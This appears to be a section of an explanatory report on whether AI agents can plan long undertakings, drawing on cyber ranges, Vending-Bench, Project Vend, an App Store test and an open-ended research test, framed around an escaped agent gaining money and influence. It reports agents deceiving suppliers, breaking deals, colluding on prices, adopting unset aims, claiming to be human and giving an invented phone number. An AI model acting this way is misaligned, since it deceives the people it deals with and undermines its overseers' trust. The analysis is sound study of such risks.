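In computer security, agents have improved on both kinds of test. AISI runs a suite of narrow tasks that each test a particular skill. It reports that the length of task models can complete in this suite has doubled every few months, and that the pace is increasing. AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where it can study attacks safely. In 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

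If the steps were independent, an agent would have to complete each one about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish an agent at 96% from one at 98%, although the second would finish twice as often. So when agents are close to perfect on single steps, these tests may understate how fast they are improving at the whole task.

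With only ten runs per version, the later version would do at least this much better about 18% of the time even if the two were equally good. But even three complete runs show that an agent can sometimes finish a long sequence of steps.

This is probably the best evidence that improvement on components leads to improvement on whole undertakings. The designers counted the 32 steps, but an agent in a range has to find its own route, so AISI groups ranges with tests in realistic, open-ended environments. However, the designers built a route, so they know one exists. An agent attacking a real company might find no route, or might have to recognise that giving up is the sensible choice. A simulation also overstates an agent's ability if nobody in it is watching and responding.

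Agents have also chosen intermediate aims when nobody was testing whether they could. According to METR's report on the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents working on a scored task adopted aims that nobody had set, though a score is a far more definite final aim than influence.

### A simulated year in business

Testers have studied gaining money more fully from end to end than any other convergent subgoal. The company Andon Labs created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. In an early version, one Claude agent tried to report its $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

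In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year. It decides what to buy, what to charge and how to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, each run begins with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

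The vending test has an exact measure of success but does not prescribe the decisions. The table combines balances from Futurism and from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* with Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy.

| Who runs the business | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 |
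| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| A person with a strong strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 |

Opus 5 made more than 20 times its starting money, which favours the view that agents can choose their own steps toward a checkable goal. But it ended with only 18% of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could reach, which suggests that agents choose much worse steps than they could. The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy would earn, not a result from people playing the game.

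Opus 5's balance doesn't measure planning judgment alone. TechRepublic reports that the model made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 earned less but behaved better than earlier models, which had used deception and power-seeking to raise their balances. A model that won't cheat suppliers might earn less than one that will, even if it plans equally well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, a step back toward the earlier models' behaviour.

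In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both report the $11,182 as a result from this version, but TechFeed gives it as the solo score and reports separate results for the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 ended with over a third less than when it ran the business alone, but two competitors at the same location might reduce anyone's sales, so we can't attribute the drop to poor judgment.

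The benchmark also makes planning easier than it would be for an agent on the run. The agent knows what to maximise and can see its balance during the year. A bad order usually costs it some money but doesn't end the business. It never has to decide when to stop earning and start spending on something else, as an agent seeking money to gain influence eventually would.

### A shop with real customers

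Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real business of the same kind, a small shop that the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. The first shopkeeper, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

In the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. By the end, the shop had few loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Better models explain part of the improvement, but people also gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. They also told it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Anthropic considers this instruction among the most effective changes, and compares it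 to the procedures and checklists that keep human employees from making common mistakes.

This result supports both sides. The shopkeeper's main weakness was judgment, because it could carry out a sale well but didn't see when it shouldn't make one. Yet people corrected much of this with a few instructions, which suggests that an agent may not need very good judgment if somebody writes down the rules it lacks. The result doesn't show whether an agent acting alone could write such rules for itself. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent built on the same model. The manager cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

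The agents remained easy to fool. They nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price before an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage. Kapoor and colleagues report that journalists at the Wall Street Journal later got the shopkeeper to give away all its products.

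An agent this gullible would probably do badly against a developer's security staff. But Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so acted like a friend who wants to be nice. A model trained differently might be harder to exploit. Most customers outside an AI company also don't try for months to trick a vending machine.

People also did part of the work. The agent needed a person to pay for purchases, and employees delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar division of labour across seven real vending machines, where agents made all the business decisions and could ask the company to help with physical tasks for a fee. Kapoor and colleagues report that, in a later phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna more to decide by putting it in charge of a San Francisco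 shop with a three-year lease. The company told it to make a profit, which included hiring people and designing the brand.

### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by people it didn't control. The success condition was exact, because the app either appears in the store or doesn't.

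The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, took 45 minutes to create and submit a breathing-exercise app. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision, which the team had told the agent to do every five minutes. Without being told to, the agent changed how it did these checks to make them much cheaper.

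It made two errors. It couldn't find the login details it had already received, so a person had to step in, and it gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The reviewers approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues thought this close enough to full automation that they warned Apple about possible spam four weeks before publishing their results.

The experiment supports the view that good performance on checkable steps carries over to whole undertakings, even those that involve outsiders and a long wait. However, the agent didn't need to work out the steps, because Apple publishes its requirements and its forms list each required item in turn. The agent also had help that a spammer could supply but an escaped agent might not have. The team ran two practice sessions and spent about eight hours setting up the agent's computer and accounts, and Apple's rules required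 a person to approve the final publication.

The invented phone number would be a more serious mistake in an undertaking where somebody checked it. We also can't tell from one success how often an agent would make mistakes like this.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) most clearly separate carrying out steps from choosing them, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data.

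For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then marked the results as conference reviewers would. This tests the whole undertaking, using expert judgment instead of an exact success condition.

The agents did all the engineering, although before the experiment 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

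The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, and the authors found them reasonable. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It never started over, and it argued in its paper that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work.

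These agents could check their work by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy rejected every draft, and the AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Repeated checking can make up for poor judgment only if an agent does something useful when a check fails. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

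Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the first setup had caused the problems. This agent found a better set of real data but made many of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Of these results, this one best supports the view that choosing subgoals is the hard part. The same agents, working on the same projects, could do nearly every definite step but couldn't choose a series of steps that led to a good paper. The contrast with the iPhone app is also informative because Kirgis and colleagues used similar agent software for both, but only the app had an exact result to aim for and a published route to it.

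The results call for caution because the experiment covered only two questions. The authors who marked the papers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward negative conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

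A leading conference also expects originality, but an agent may not need it for harmful projects that follow known methods. The agents' other failures are harder to dismiss, because an agent that abandons good plans after a weak test, or keeps a bad plan after every reviewer has rejected it, would struggle with almost any long undertaking that doesn't come with instructions.
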